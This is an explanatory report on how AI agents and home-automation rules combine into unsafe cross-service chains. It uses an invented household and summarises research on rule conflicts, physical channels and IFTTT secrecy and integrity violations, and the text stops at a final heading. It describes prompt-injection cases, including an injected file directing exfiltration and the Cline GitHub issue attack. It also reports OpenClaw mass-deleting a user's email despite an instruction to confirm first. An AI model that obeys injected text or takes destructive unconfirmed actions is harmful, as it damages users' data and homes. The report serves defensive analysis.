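# Cross-service action chains as an attack surface for tool-using AI agents

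## What is a cross-service action chain, and how does an AI agent create one?

An action chain is a series of actions in which each one causes or enables the next. A chain is cross-service when its steps take place in different services, as when a new entry in an online calendar switches on a heater. People have built such chains on purpose since the early 2010s, using web services that connect household devices to mail, calendars and other accounts. Other chains form by accident, when two automations set up months apart involve the same inbox or room and one triggers the other. AI agents, which are language models that can operate external services for a user, now add steps to these chains.

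A system's attack surface is all the points at which an outsider can influence it. Chains enlarge the attack surface in a way that is easy to overlook. For example, a window opener that accepts no commands from the internet is still exposed to strangers if they can add entries to a calendar, a calendar entry can trigger a heater, and the heater can trigger the window opener.

### Rules and the links between them

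The older building block of these chains is the rule, a stored instruction of the form "if this event happens, do that", which runs automatically. Services that store and run users' rules, such as IFTTT (short for "if this, then that"), Zapier and Samsung's SmartThings, are called trigger-action platforms. IFTTT first called its rules recipes and later renamed them applets.

A rule has a trigger, an action and sometimes a condition. *Charting the Attack Surface of Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (Wang, Datta et al., 2019) uses a general model in which each rule has one trigger and one or more actions, each with its own condition. In one example, a rule opens a window when the temperature rises above 30°C, provided that the owner is at home and the time is between 8am and 6pm. The rise above 30°C is the trigger, and opening the window is the action. Presence and time of day form the condition,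 which the platform checks after the trigger fires. A careful user would put safety checks in the conditions, but four of the eight platforms compared in the paper, including Zapier and Apple's HomeKit, did not offer them then.

Rules can also pass data from the trigger to the action. An email trigger on IFTTT, for example, provides the subject line and the sender's address, and the user can have the rule insert either into the action, such as using it as the text of a message. If the rule inserts the subject line, whoever wrote the subject line controls part of what the action does.

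Two rules can connect in two ways. Wang and colleagues define an explicit link as one where the first rule's action and the second rule's trigger belong to the same service, and carrying out the action directly satisfies the trigger. In their example, one rule unlocks a door when a sensor detects motion, and another sends a text message when the door unlocks. The lock appears in both rules, so anyone who reads them side by side can see the connection.

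An implicit link forms when the first action changes something outside any service the two steps share, such as the temperature of a room, and that change satisfies the second trigger. Wang and colleagues give the example of a rule that turns on a heater when the user is home and another that opens a window when the temperature is high. Only the second rule mentions temperature, so to find the link, a person or a program has to know that heaters warm rooms, which isn't written in either rule.

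A chain of rules runs until it reaches an action that triggers no further rule or a condition that is false at that moment.

### Agents, tool calls and access

An agent starts from a request in ordinary language and does not need a stored "if" rule. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a language model turns the request into a plan and carries it out with the tools available to it. A tool call is one request from the agent to an outside service, for example, to read mail or switch on a heater. The service returns a result, which is added to the text the model reads, and the model then chooses the next call or stops.

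Suppose a user types "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", an example from the same paper. The agent reads today's calendar entries and writes an email containing them. It connects the calendar to the mail account for this one task, without a stored rule, and may make a different connection for the next request. This is the basic difference from a trigger-action platform, where the user can read a list of the connections. An agent may also work from a standing request, or take a particular step that nobody requested. Krebs on Security (2026) describes OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, as designed to act on the user's behalf without waiting for a prompt, and as most useful when it has complete access to the user's digital life.

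To call a tool, an agent needs to know what the service can do. Many services now provide this information through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards. A service runs an MCP server, a program that publishes a list of tools with a description of each and the inputs it takes. The AI application connects to the server and passes the list to the model. The MCP page on tools describes them as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and call them by itself, based on the context and the user's prompts.

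The application can connect to several servers at once, which the standard's documentation presents as its main attraction. The example in Model Context Protocol's *server concepts* is a travel planner with one server for flights and hotels, one for weather, and one for calendar and email. The user picks "Plan a vacation". The model reads the calendar to find free dates, searches for flights and hotels, checks the forecast, books the trip, adds it to the calendar and emails the details. The documentation notes that a prompt supplied by the travel server can lead the model to call a tool on the weather server. This cross-service action chain does what the user wanted, and it also lets text from one service determine what happens in another.

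The travel example includes a request for the user to confirm the booking. More generally, the Model Context Protocol specification requires applications to obtain the user's explicit consent before calling any tool, but states that the protocol cannot enforce this. Whether the user is asked therefore depends on the application's developers.

Access is separate from discovery. When a user links an account, they typically log in at the service and approve the connection, and the service's authorization system issues an access token, a credential that lets another program act in the service on the user's behalf. The token comes with scopes, a list of the things it permits, such as reading calendar entries but not changing them. Trigger-action platforms hold these tokens for the accounts that their users' rules use, and agents hold them for their tools. The Model Context Protocol's authorization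 rules are optional for implementers and build on OAuth, a widely used web standard. Under these rules, the agent's application attaches the token to every request. If the scopes do not cover a request, the server should refuse it and list the scopes that would, and the application can then ask for a broader token.

The same rules require a server to reject any token that was not issued for it, so a calendar token does not work on the mail server. This keeps the services apart unless one agent holds both tokens. That agent can use the mail token to read text from the mail server and the calendar token to write it to the calendar server, and both requests are valid. A token identifies the user the agent is acting for but does not record where the text in the request came from.

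Agents can now connect to ordinary home platforms in this way. Google opened Google Home to outside agents through MCP on 16 September 2026, in early access for some subscribers in the United States (Constantin, 2026, *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents*). The open-source home automation system Home Assistant also has an MCP server, which apps such as ChatGPT and Claude can use to control devices and read the current state of the home (Home Assistant, *Model Context Protocol*).

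A language model receives the user's request and the results of its tool calls as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell its user's instructions from instructions that appear in an email. Prompt injection exploits this with text in an email, invitation or web page that an agent treats as an instruction, although its user never gave it. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which a website runs text from a form field as a database command. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to find this month's invoices among a user's files and email them to the accounting department. If one of the files contains instructions to read other files and send them to an outside address, a naively built agent may follow those instructions too.

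### An invented household

The following household is invented. It is simpler than a real one, which makes it easier to see where each step comes from. It has one resident, one agent and two rules:

- The agent has access to the resident's mail and calendar. The resident has asked it to copy meeting invitations from the mail into the calendar.
- Rule 1 turns on the heater when a calendar event marked "home" starts. The resident works from home on some days and likes the room warm.
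- Rule 2 opens the window when the room passes 28°C.

Neither rule has a condition. The heater is a plain electric one on a smart plug, with no thermostat of its own.

Now a stranger sends the resident an invitation to a meeting on Thursday at two o'clock, with "home" in the field for the place.

1. The agent reads the new mail and finds an invitation. Copying invitations is its task, so it makes a second tool call and creates a calendar event with the same title, time and place.
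2. On Thursday at two the event starts. It is marked "home", so Rule 1 fires and the heater comes on. The resident is out.
3. The room warms up over the afternoon. When it passes 28°C, Rule 2 fires and the window opens on an empty home.

Each part worked as the resident had specified. The agent copied an invitation, the heater came on for a "home" event, and the window opened in a hot room. The tokens were valid throughout, and the stranger didn't need access to the calendar, the heater or the window.

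The three connections in this chain are of different kinds. The heater and window are linked implicitly, through the temperature of the room. The agent's new event and Rule 1 are linked explicitly, through the calendar, but with a delay, since Rule 1 fires when the event starts and not when the agent creates it. (Read strictly, Wang and colleagues' definition requires the action to satisfy the trigger directly, whereas here the start time must also arrive.) The agent connects mail and calendar by reading one service and writing to the other, not through a link between two rules.

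That last connection changed what the rules meant, although their wording stayed the same. Before the agent was added, the calendar held only what the resident had typed into it, so an event marked "home" was a fair sign that the resident would be at home. Now it also holds what other people have sent. Limiting Rule 1 to events created from the resident's own account would not help, because the agent creates its events from that account. Requiring someone to be at home for Rule 2 to run would stop the chain at the window, but the heater would still run all afternoon.

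The invitation contained only a place name, which the agent copied faithfully as part of doing its job. Because the invitation gave no instruction, this was not a prompt injection, and a filter that searched incoming mail for hidden commands would have found nothing. In a prompt injection, the stranger might write in the meeting description that the assistant should also delete the resident's other appointments for that day. That attack would work only if the agent mistook the stranger's text for its user's wishes.

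### Accident and exploitation

The same window can open with no stranger involved. A friend invites the resident to an online quiz and enters "home" as the place, meaning that each person plays from their own home. The resident joins from a hotel. The heater at home comes on, the room passes 28°C, and the window opens, though neither of them intended this.

Wang and colleagues treat both accidental chains and the deliberate exploitation of chains as threats. Their attacker may discover a harmful interaction between individually harmless rules, or set off a trigger by manipulating an outside service, without breaking into devices or cracking communication protocols. Everything after that happens through rules that the user legitimately installed. Their model also includes misconfiguration because earlier studies had found that users often make errors when they write rules.

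Accidents and attacks call for different evidence. For accidents, it matters how often the circumstances coincide, and a chain that needs an absent resident, a "home" event and a warm day may be rare enough to tolerate. Rarity is much weaker protection against an attacker, who can choose the time of the meeting. The attacker lacks knowledge of the household and has to find out or guess that the word "home" triggers an action, but invitations are easy to send and a wrong guess does the attacker little harm.

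Cases of both kinds have already occurred. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, said OpenClaw had begun mass-deleting her email although she had told it to confirm before acting. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer, according to Krebs on Security. No attacker was involved. This is one user's account of one evidently faulty run within a single service, so it shows an agent doing unrequested damage but not a cross-service chain.

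The other case, which did cross services, involved the coding assistant Cline. An automated workflow on the software platform GitHub started a Cline AI session whenever anyone opened an issue, which is a public note reporting a problem. On 28 January 2026 an attacker opened an issue whose title resembled a performance report but contained an instruction to install a certain package. The attacker then exploited several other weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official Cline update, which put OpenClaw on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. Any GitHub user could have opened that issue, just as anyone with the resident's address can send an invitation.

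## How do rules that are sensible alone combine into unsafe behaviour?

A resident of the invented household who checks Rule 1 and Rule 2 separately will find nothing wrong with either. Wang and colleagues wrote a program called iRuler that searches a whole set of rules for harmful combinations, which they divide into six classes of conflict, each defined on a graph.

### Rules drawn as a graph

The graph's nodes are triggers, conditions and actions. A rule is a set {t, c, a}, with an arrow from its trigger t to its condition c and another from c to its action a. Arrows also run between rules, from an action to any trigger it can set off, through an explicit or implicit link, and to any condition it can make true or false. A rule without a condition gets an empty one that is always true.

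When an event sets off a trigger, activity spreads along all its outgoing arrows. It passes through triggers and actions automatically, but through a condition only if that condition is true at that moment. A path p is one route that activity can take, and P is the set of all valid paths.

In the definitions below, t, c and a belong to the rule being examined, aᵢ is the action of some other rule, and a′ is the opposite of a, as with locking and unlocking. The sign ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every", and ∈ before a path means "lies on".

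| Conflict | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Condition bypass | ∃ p ∈ P: t, a ∈ p and c ∉ p | Some path leads from the trigger to the action without passing the condition |
| Condition block | ∀ p ∈ P: ACTIVATE(aᵢ) ⇒ OFF(c) | Another rule's action always makes the condition false |
| Action revert | ∃ p ∈ P: ACTIVATE(a) ⇒ ACTIVATE(a′) | The action sets off its own opposite |
| Action conflict | ∃ p₁, p₂ ∈ P: t, a ∈ p₁ and t, a′ ∈ p₂ and p₁ ⊄ p₂ | The trigger leads to the action and to its opposite by separate paths, in no fixed order |
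| Action loop | ∃ p ∈ P: ACTIVATE(a) ⇒ ACTIVATE(a) | The action leads back to itself |
| Action duplicate | ∃ p₁, p₂ ∈ P: a ∈ p₁ and a ∈ p₂ and p₁ ≠ p₂ | Two different paths lead to the same action |

The double arrow has to mean "leads to". If it meant logical implication, every action would count as a loop, since any statement implies itself.

### What the six conflicts look like

The window rule described earlier, which opens the window above 30°C only if the owner is at home during the day, is vulnerable to condition bypass. Suppose the same home has a second rule that opens the window above 30°C with no other condition. Temperatures above 30°C trigger both rules, so the window opens whether or not anyone is home. An action is only as well protected as the weakest condition on any path to it, so adding the stricter rule doesn't help unless the user also deletes the unconditional one.

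Condition block is the reverse problem, in which an action that should happen never does. Suppose a rule notifies the user if a sensor detects motion at the door while the alarm system is armed. If another rule disarms the system whenever there is motion at the door, the notification may never arrive. It will also never arrive if no rule or person arms the system. Wang and colleagues count both cases as condition block, although the formal definition covers only cases where something switches the condition off.

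In one pair of applets in their data, the first turned the lights on when it detected motion, and the second turned the lights off whenever a light came on, which is a simple action revert. They were more worried by a rule that disconnected a HomeSeer smart-home device from Wi-Fi as soon as it was turned on, because the device then could not receive commands.

A revert always ends the same way, whereas an action conflict can go either way. If one rule unlocks the door when there is motion and another locks it every day at 11pm, then motion at exactly 11pm leaves the door either locked or unlocked, depending on which command the platform happens to carry out last. (This example has two triggers. The definition in symbols has one, but the authors note that a more general version would allow several.)

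One loop they found involved no household device. One applet had IFTTT phone the user whenever a new appointment appeared in their calendar. Another added an appointment to the calendar whenever the user missed a call. If the user missed the first call, the applets would keep adding appointments and calling until the user picked up. Loops can also do physical harm. Earlier research had shown that an attacker could make a smart bulb flash like a strobe, which might cause seizures.

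Duplicate actions matter when doing something twice is worse than doing it once, as with giving a dose of medicine or making a payment. Turning off a lamp twice is harmless. Duplicates also include pairs of commands where one covers the other, such as "turn off device" and "turn off all devices".

None of these definitions refers to what the user wanted. A light that switches off shortly after coming on may be a fault or a deliberate way to save energy, and the graph is the same in both cases. iRuler therefore reports possible conflicts and lets the user decide how serious they are.

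### How iRuler searches

To search for conflicts, iRuler turns the rules into a simplified model of the home. Each device has attributes and commands. A heater, for example, has a switch that is on or off and two commands that change it. Some commands also affect shared quantities such as temperature. The model keeps a separate temperature for each room, so that a heater in the bedroom does not trigger a rule that opens a window when the kitchen gets warm. Each unit of time that a heater is on raises the room's temperature by a set rate, which defaults to 1. To reduce computation, the model skips values that no rule mentions, for example going straight from a timer at 8am to the next one at 9am.

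iRuler then applies model checking, an automatic search through the states a system can reach for one that breaks a stated property. It takes each combination of device states as a starting point, follows every change that the rules and the passage of time allow, and looks for a state that matches one of the conflicts. Along the way it collects constraints, such as "the temperature is above the setpoint", and passes them to a solver, which discards routes whose constraints cannot all hold at once.

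The search has a depth limit, which is 15 steps in Wang and colleagues' example. It returns either a route to a bad state or "no solution". The user can follow a route to see which rules are involved. With this limit, a result of "no solution" does not rule out a conflict that takes 16 steps to appear.

### Guessing the links in closed services

The search needs the graph, which IFTTT did not publish. Each applet's trigger and action were public, but whether an action could set off a trigger in the same service depended on software that only the company that ran the service could see. In October 2018 the researchers collected the public descriptions of 315,393 applets and 674 services from the IFTTT website and tried to infer the missing links from the text.

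The cautious approach is to assume that every action in a service can set off every trigger in the same service. This gave 6,637 links, many of them absurd. SmartThings, for instance, has an action that locks a door and a trigger that fires when humidity rises, but locking a door does not raise humidity.

To filter out such links, the researchers used language-processing software to extract the main verb and object from each description. From "This action will turn off the air conditioner", the software extracts "turn off" and "air conditioner". A classifier then compares an action with a trigger on twelve features, such as how similar the verbs are and whether one object is part of the other, as a lock is part of a door. To train and test the classifier, one author spent about 40 hours labelling the links in 512 services by hand, and a second author spent 5 hours checking the labels. The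 researchers tuned the classifier to keep doubtful links, reasoning that a false link causes a needless warning while a missing one hides a real conflict.

The classifier kept 22.3% of the false links, so it removed nearly 78% of them. It also removed 9.2% of the true links. Wang and colleagues report that it removed 72% of the false links, but these rates suggest that 72% is the share of all links removed. If so, about nine in ten of the original links were false. The rates cover the services used for training as well as those held back for testing, so the classifier would probably do somewhat worse on unfamiliar services.

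Some mistakes came from the language tools, which often scored "open" and "close" as similar because the two words appear in similar contexts. The tools therefore linked actions to triggers that were their opposites.

From these links, the researchers estimated that about 65% of IFTTT applets had an action that could explicitly trigger another applet. Only 3.2% could do so implicitly, for example by changing the temperature. Most possible chains on IFTTT, which mainly connects online accounts, therefore ran through those accounts, and an agent with access to mail and a calendar can join them.

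### What the 66% figure measures

A conflict needs at least two rules in the same home, but IFTTT keeps each user's rules private, so Wang and colleagues assembled plausible sets from the public applets. Their main method started at a random point in the graph and moved from applet to applet, favouring those that many people had installed. They built sets of 2 to 60 rules this way, with 50 trials at each size, and 66% of the sets contained at least one possible conflict.

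The rule sets behind the 66% figure are synthetic: a program assembled them, and no household is known to have run any of them. The figure describes what the catalogue of applets makes possible, not the share of IFTTT users whose homes are dangerous.

Several factors raise the figure. Sampling rules by walking along the links tends to pick connected ones, and a real user's rules may not be connected. IFTTT keeps applets' conditions private, so the researchers assumed that any action that could set off a trigger would do so. Duplication was by far the most common conflict, which is unsurprising in a catalogue where many people publish applets that do the same thing.

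Other choices lower the 66% figure. Without the conditions, iRuler could not check for condition bypass or condition block on IFTTT, so the figure covers only four of the six classes. The classifier had also dropped some true links.

Another way to build rule sets is to treat all the applets one person has published as that person's own set. Among people with at least ten rules, about one in five would then have a conflict other than duplication. This figure is easier to interpret because one person wrote all the rules in each set, although nobody knows whether that person ran them all together.

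In one case the researchers found, one applet armed a Scout home alarm every day from 10am until the user's phone joined the home Wi-Fi, and another turned off that Wi-Fi at 9:55am. With both installed, the alarm would arm while the user was at home, and the phone could not join the Wi-Fi to disarm it. The longest loop the researchers saw ran through nine rules in a set of 30, which few people would spot by reading the rules.

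### Links through the physical world

iRuler can follow a link through temperature if someone has told it that heaters raise the temperature. Finding such links without being told, and establishing whether they occur in a real room, became a line of research of its own. Its central idea is the physical channel, the shared quantity behind an implicit link, such as temperature, light, sound or motion.

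Ding and Hu (2018), in *On the safety of IoT device physical interaction control*, looked for these channels with a tool called IoTMon. It uses the descriptions of home automation apps to infer which physical quantities each app's devices affect or sense, then links the apps that share one. Among 185 official SmartThings apps, each a small program containing one or more rules, IoTMon found 162 hidden chains through physical surroundings and rated 37 of them highly risky based on their physical influence. Like the 66%, these numbers describe a catalogue, so they show which apps could interact if somebody installed them together and put the devices close enough.

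Text is a poor guide to physical effects, because people describe devices by their purpose. The description of a robot vacuum cleaner talks about cleaning and doesn't mention that the robot also sets off motion sensors. Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan (2026), in *SHACR*, give an example in which two rules conflict through the electrical wiring. One rule turns off a smart plug at night to save energy, and another turns on a security camera when everyone is out, but the camera is powered through that plug, so it can't run at night. They also tested how well a language model finds conflicts with and without knowledge of physical effects, using a testbed of 203 rules across 70 apartments. Working from the rules alone, the model scored 0.59 on a scale where 1 means that it found every conflict and raised no false alarms. When it also had a map of the devices and their physical effects, it scored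 0.79.

Ozmen, Celik and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities*, measured the effects instead. They worked in an actual house with 14 devices that act on their surroundings, six sensors and 39 popular apps. Their tool, IoTSeer, starts from standard equations for how each physical quantity behaves. For heat it uses the diffusion equation

∂T/∂t = α ∂²T/∂x²

where T is temperature, t is time, x is the distance from the device and α is a constant for how fast heat spreads. The researchers then ran each device for about 30 minutes, recorded what every sensor picked up, and adjusted the equations to fit that particular house. This took seven hours in all. Where a device had no effect that the sensors could tell from background noise, IoTSeer dropped the link.

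IoTSeer also adds up the effects of several devices, which earlier tools mostly ignored. Sound levels in decibels combine as

L = 10 log₁₀(10^(L₁/10) + 10^(L₂/10) + …)

so three machines that each produce 60 decibels at a sensor produce about 65 together. If the sensor reacts at 63, no single machine sets it off, but all three at once do. (The numbers are invented, but the house had a case of this kind, with an air conditioner, a washing machine and a dryer.)

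Ozmen and colleagues used the user's purpose, which iRuler's definitions leave out, to decide what counts as a fault. An effect is unintended if it sets off an app that the user installed for another reason. People install motion-triggered apps to respond to people, so the effect is unintended when a vacuum cleaner triggers one. IoTSeer then simulates the house and keeps changing the devices' start times, moving closer to a violation each time, until it finds one or reaches 100 tests.

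It found 16 violations, and the researchers reproduced all of them with the real devices. The robot vacuum's movement caused five of them. It unlocked a door, turned on the heater, the lights and the television, and made an app phone the user. The garbage disposal was loud enough to set off three apps. In one longer chain, setting the home to "away" started the vacuum, the vacuum set off the motion sensor, the motion turned on the heater, and the heat turned on a light. The light came on 56 seconds after the heater in the simulation and about 65 seconds after it in the house.

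Ozmen and colleagues' analysis found that, of the earlier approaches, iRuler would have detected none of the 16 violations, and IoTMon would have detected two while raising 18 false alarms. The comparison is a little unfair because 14 of the 16 are violations only under the new definition of an unintended effect, which the older tools were not built to check. The false alarms are better evidence of a weakness. For example, IoTMon linked the oven to the temperature sensor, although the oven alone did not warm the sensor enough to trigger anything.

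### The invented household as a graph

We can draw the household from the previous section the same way. Solid arrows run inside a rule and dashed arrows run between rules. The agent has no stored rule for copying invitations, so the diagram shows its standing task as if it were a rule.

```
invitation arrives  →  (no condition)  →  create calendar event
        ⇢  through the calendar, when the event starts
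"home" event starts →  (no condition)  →  turn on heater
        ⇢  through the room's temperature
room passes 28°C    →  (no condition)  →  open window
```

There is a single path from top to bottom, and every condition on it is empty, so nothing on it can stop the activity. The conflict is an action revert, because turning on the heater leads to opening the window, which lets out the heat. Only the effect is reverted. The heater stays on and keeps using electricity, so a program that listed "turn off heater" as the only opposite of "turn on heater" would miss the conflict.

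In the invented household, only a calendar event can start the heater, so the chain ends when the window opens. A small change would make it a loop. Marghalani and colleagues describe a home where the heater comes on when the room is cold, so the open window cools the room, the cold restarts the heater, and the two rules keep triggering each other.

"Action revert" accurately describes the wasted heat, but not the worse problem that a stranger's message has caused a window to open in an empty home. None of the six classes covers that problem, because none records who caused the first event or whether anyone is home. IoTSeer's test for unintended effects would miss it too, since it normally treats any source of heat as an intended trigger for a temperature rule. Ozmen and colleagues had to add separate safety rules for cases like this, including rules that a window must not open while the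 heater is on and that windows must stay closed while the home is in "away" mode.

### From a possible conflict to an actual harm

The best evidence on how many possible links are real comes from *IOTSAFE*, a 2021 follow-up to IoTMon. Ding, Hu and Cheng set up a three-room test apartment with 33 devices and 21 apps, listed the physical links that IoTMon's method predicted, and then switched the devices on to see which links occurred. Only 22 of the 130 predicted links did, or about one in six. The tests also found 17 links that the method had not predicted, for a total of 39.

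Many predictions failed for ordinary reasons, such as the heater and the thermometer being in different rooms. The method also linked the heater with the smoke detector because the words are related, although the heater never produced smoke. It missed equally ordinary links, such as the coffee machine raising the humidity and the television affecting the light sensor. Such a list would give a resident a hundred false warnings and omit nearly half of the real links.

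The model and the real room can also differ in timing, because a heater stays hot for a while after it turns off. Ding and colleagues found that a room with a rule to turn off the heater at 82°F (about 28°C) could still reach 85°F (about 29°C) and stay there for around half an hour. A window rule set between those two temperatures would fire after the heater had turned off, when few people would suspect the heater.

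Moving devices or furniture can break confirmed links and create new ones, so an earlier check of the home may no longer be accurate. When Ozmen and colleagues moved the television and two sensors, three of the physical causes behind the violations they had found disappeared. Two new ones appeared because the sound sensor was now close enough to the washing machine and the dryer for either to set it off alone.

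What people do in the home may matter too. Ozmen and colleagues had someone cook and exercise near the sensors and saw no detectable change in the readings. *From Ideal to Real* (2026) used language models to simulate residents in a software copy of a home and found more vulnerabilities with them than without them, though simulated residents are weak evidence about real ones. The two results are compatible if people make a difference mainly by operating devices at unexpected times, and much less by warming the air or making noise.

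A real link between apps does not always cause harm. For the robot vacuum to let in a burglar, the resident must have installed both apps, the robot must pass the motion sensor while nobody is home, and somebody must try the door before it locks again. The experiments in the house confirmed that the robot's movement can lead to an unlocked door. They could not show how often the rest happens, because the researchers chose the 39 apps themselves and nobody was using them in daily life. None of these studies counts burglaries, injuries or other losses in homes where people live.

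An attacker does not have to rely entirely on coincidence. Ozmen and colleagues point out that an attacker who finds a flaw in the vacuum's own control app can start the vacuum at a chosen moment, and can learn which devices and apps a home has by listening to its network traffic.

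## How often do automations let strangers' data in or private data out?

iRuler ignores who causes an event, so it can't identify a stranger's influence. In *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite* (2017), Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues worked out who could cause each IFTTT trigger and action in their data, and who could find out about it. They then looked for integrity violations, in which a less trusted source influences a more trusted action or device, and secrecy violations, in which private information flows to people who should not see it.

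### Levels of secrecy and integrity

Each trigger and action has a secrecy level, which depends on who can know the event happened, and an integrity level, which depends on who can make it happen.

| | Level | Who | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Private | Only the user | Receiving a text message |
| | Restricted physical | People nearby | A lamp blinking |
| | Restricted online | A limited online audience | A post to Facebook friends |
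| | Public | Anyone | A public photo on Flickr |
| Integrity | Trusted | Only the user | Changing the user's Facebook status |
| | Trusted other | A source that outsiders can hardly manipulate | A weather report |
| | Restricted physical | People in the home | Switching a smart plug |
| | Restricted online | Friends or followers | Tagging the user in a photo |
| | Untrusted group | Strangers acting together | Voting a forum post to the top |
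| | Untrusted | Anyone | Sending the user an email |

A rule is safe if it meets both of these conditions:

secrecy(trigger) ⊑ secrecy(action)

integrity(trigger) ⊑ integrity(action)

The sign ⊑ means "is the same as or below", and the levels run in this order:

public ⊑ restricted ⊑ private

trusted ⊑ trusted other ⊑ restricted ⊑ untrusted group ⊑ untrusted

Informally, everyone who can notice the action should already be able to notice the trigger, and everyone who can cause the trigger should already be able to cause the action. Neither restricted level ranks above the other, because the people in a user's home and the user's Facebook friends are different groups. A flow between the two levels is therefore a violation in either direction.

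One example is a rule that changes the user's phone wallpaper to each new photo on a subreddit, a Reddit forum. Anyone with an account can post there, so the trigger is untrusted. Only the user should be able to change the wallpaper, so the action is trusted. Untrusted is above trusted, so the rule violates integrity, and any Reddit user can put an embarrassing picture on the phone. If the rule waits for the photo with the most votes, the trigger's level drops to untrusted group, but the rule still violates integrity. It doesn't violate secrecy, because the photo was already public.

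Another rule publicly uploads every photo from the phone's front camera to Flickr. Only the user can trigger it, so it doesn't violate integrity, but it makes private photos public. The researchers imagine a traveller who sets up a similar rule to document a road trip, forgets to remove it, and later photographs her passport, which the rule then publishes.

Some events can have more than one level. For example, a rule uploads a file to Google Drive when the user enters a certain area. People nearby can see the user arrive. The rule is safe if the Drive folder is private, but if the user shares it with housemates, an online group learns where the user is. The researchers called this a "maybe" violation, whereas a definite violation breaks the conditions whichever levels apply.

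The researchers assigned the levels by hand to 876 triggers and 470 actions. Two of them also labelled 80 recipes independently. They chose identical levels 78% of the time, and in the remaining cases one of them had only listed extra possibilities. This agreement shows that people can apply the scheme consistently, but it doesn't show that violations cause harm.

### What the 2017 study counted

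The data contained every recipe that IFTTT users had shared publicly by May 2016. The researchers merged recipes with the same trigger and action, which left 19,323. Of these, 9,637 were potentially unsafe.

| Violation | Definite and maybe | Definite only |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity only | 22.9% | 18.7% |
| Secrecy only | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| Both | 10.3% | 8.4% |
| Total | 49.9% | 37.0% |

Popular recipes were no safer or more dangerous than obscure ones. The violations varied widely in severity. The most common integrity violation was a flow from "trusted other" to "trusted", as when a story on the *New York Times* website changes something on the user's phone. Surbatovich and colleagues considered most of these benign. They were more worried about flows from untrusted sources to trusted actions, which were the next most common. About two-thirds of secrecy violations sent private information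 to a restricted group, and only 16% made it public.

The researchers examined a random sample of 200 violating recipes for possible harms. They could not think of a realistic harm for a little more than a third of them. One of these adds a line to a text file in Dropbox whenever a smart switch turns off, so someone at the switch could in theory fill up the user's storage, but each line adds only a few bytes. Most of the harmful recipes threatened embarrassment or leaked information about the user's habits. About 13% of the sample posed a risk to computers and online services. For example, one recipe copies every email attachment to OneDrive and could spread malware to all the user's devices. About 10% posed a physical risk. One turns off the lights when the last family member leaves, so a burglar could tell that the house is empty.

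Many of these harms don't require an attacker. For example, if someone says they're sick to avoid a party, their own recipe can reveal the lie by posting their step count to Facebook.

The researchers also looked for chains, using simulated users because they had no record of which recipes any one person used. Press reports from 2015 said IFTTT had about 20 million recipe runs a day and just over a million active users, which suggested roughly 20 recipes per user. The researchers drew sets of 20, 30 and 40 recipes, favouring popular ones, and repeated each draw 500 times. On average, sets of 20 contained 0.3 chains, sets of 30 contained 1.2 or 1.7 depending on the sampling method, and sets of 40 contained 2.0. Nearly all the chains were two recipes long, and more than half included an unsafe recipe.

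In one example, when someone tags the user in a Facebook photo, one recipe saves the photo to an album on the user's phone, and another posts every new photo in that album publicly on Flickr. Together they let anyone who can tag the user publish a picture from the user's Flickr account. Some of the chains probably do not exist in real homes, because the researchers assumed that any power switch could affect the temperature, whatever was plugged into it.

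### What 28 people actually had installed

*How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?* (Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues, 2020) studied 28 people who each had at least five applets, recruited through online forums on home automation in spring 2018. Four of the 2017 study's five authors also worked on this one. A browser extension collected the applets, and the participants answered a survey about how they used them. They had 732 applets in total, which the researchers split into 743 rules because a few applets had several actions.

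IFTTT had grown so much that the 2017 labels covered only 158 of these rules. The researchers relabelled everything and added levels for small trusted groups, such as family members who share an app. With the new labels, 423 rules (57%) had a potential violation. Of these, 269 had a potential secrecy violation and 319 had a potential integrity violation, and some had both.

Cobb and colleagues then read the rules in context, using the titles people had given them, the survey answers and what each action could do. Only about 10% of the secrecy violations (just over 3% of all rules) still looked likely to cause a significant secrecy problem. Just under 20% of the integrity violations (8–9% of all rules) still looked like serious integrity risks.

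Even these small shares include many rules that the researchers could not judge. Of the 61 rules with a remaining integrity risk, 40 triggered an automation in another service, such as Stringify, where the researchers often could not see what happened. The same was true of 11 of the 25 rules with a remaining secrecy risk. These rules are at least the start of a chain, so the study provides the least evidence on the cases most relevant to this report.

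### Why the two studies differ

The 2017 and 2020 studies flagged similar shares of rules, 50% and 57%, but they disagree about how often a flagged rule is a real concern. In 2017, the researchers could imagine a realistic harm for nearly two-thirds of the flagged rules they sampled, which would be almost a third of the whole catalogue. In 2020, at most 12% of all rules remained a concern. Some of the gap comes from asking different questions, since a harm that is possible for some user may be very unlikely for the person who installed the rule. Most of the rest comes from details that the labels leave out.

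The 2017 analysis allowed for other people having access to a cloud folder, and its headline figure of 50% includes the resulting "maybe" violations. When Cobb and colleagues asked about 41 rules that used cloud storage, every answer was that the folder or document was private.

The labels also don't show who sends or receives a message. A trigger that fires only for email from one chosen address has the same untrusted label as one that fires for any text message from anyone. That is cautious, because people can forge a sender's address, but it hides how much more easily a stranger can set off the second trigger. Many rules that appeared to send messages to other people sent them to the user. One participant had Alexa email him his shopping list through the action "Send an email", which can also send email to a stranger.

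The harm a violation could do depended most on what the action did. Of the 319 rules with an integrity violation, 204 only wrote to a log or notified the user, including one that sent a text message if the US Centers for Disease Control reported a zombie outbreak. Similarly, 76 of the secrecy violations could reveal information only by changing a device, and whether a lamp is on or off can't reveal much.

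The 2020 figures are more realistic, but they come from 28 home automation enthusiasts, 27 of them men. The researchers point out that people harmed by an applet may have stopped using IFTTT and left the forums. Both studies also assumed that an applet works as described, although Bastys, Balliu and Sabelfeld showed in 2018 that malicious applet makers can exploit that trust.

Four participants reported harm or unexpected behaviour, but none of it came from a secrecy or integrity violation. One person's front door unlocked while they were at Disneyland. They had just turned on location settings, and the phone sent IFTTT a position before it had determined its location, so IFTTT acted as if they were still at home.

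### Watching family, friends and neighbours

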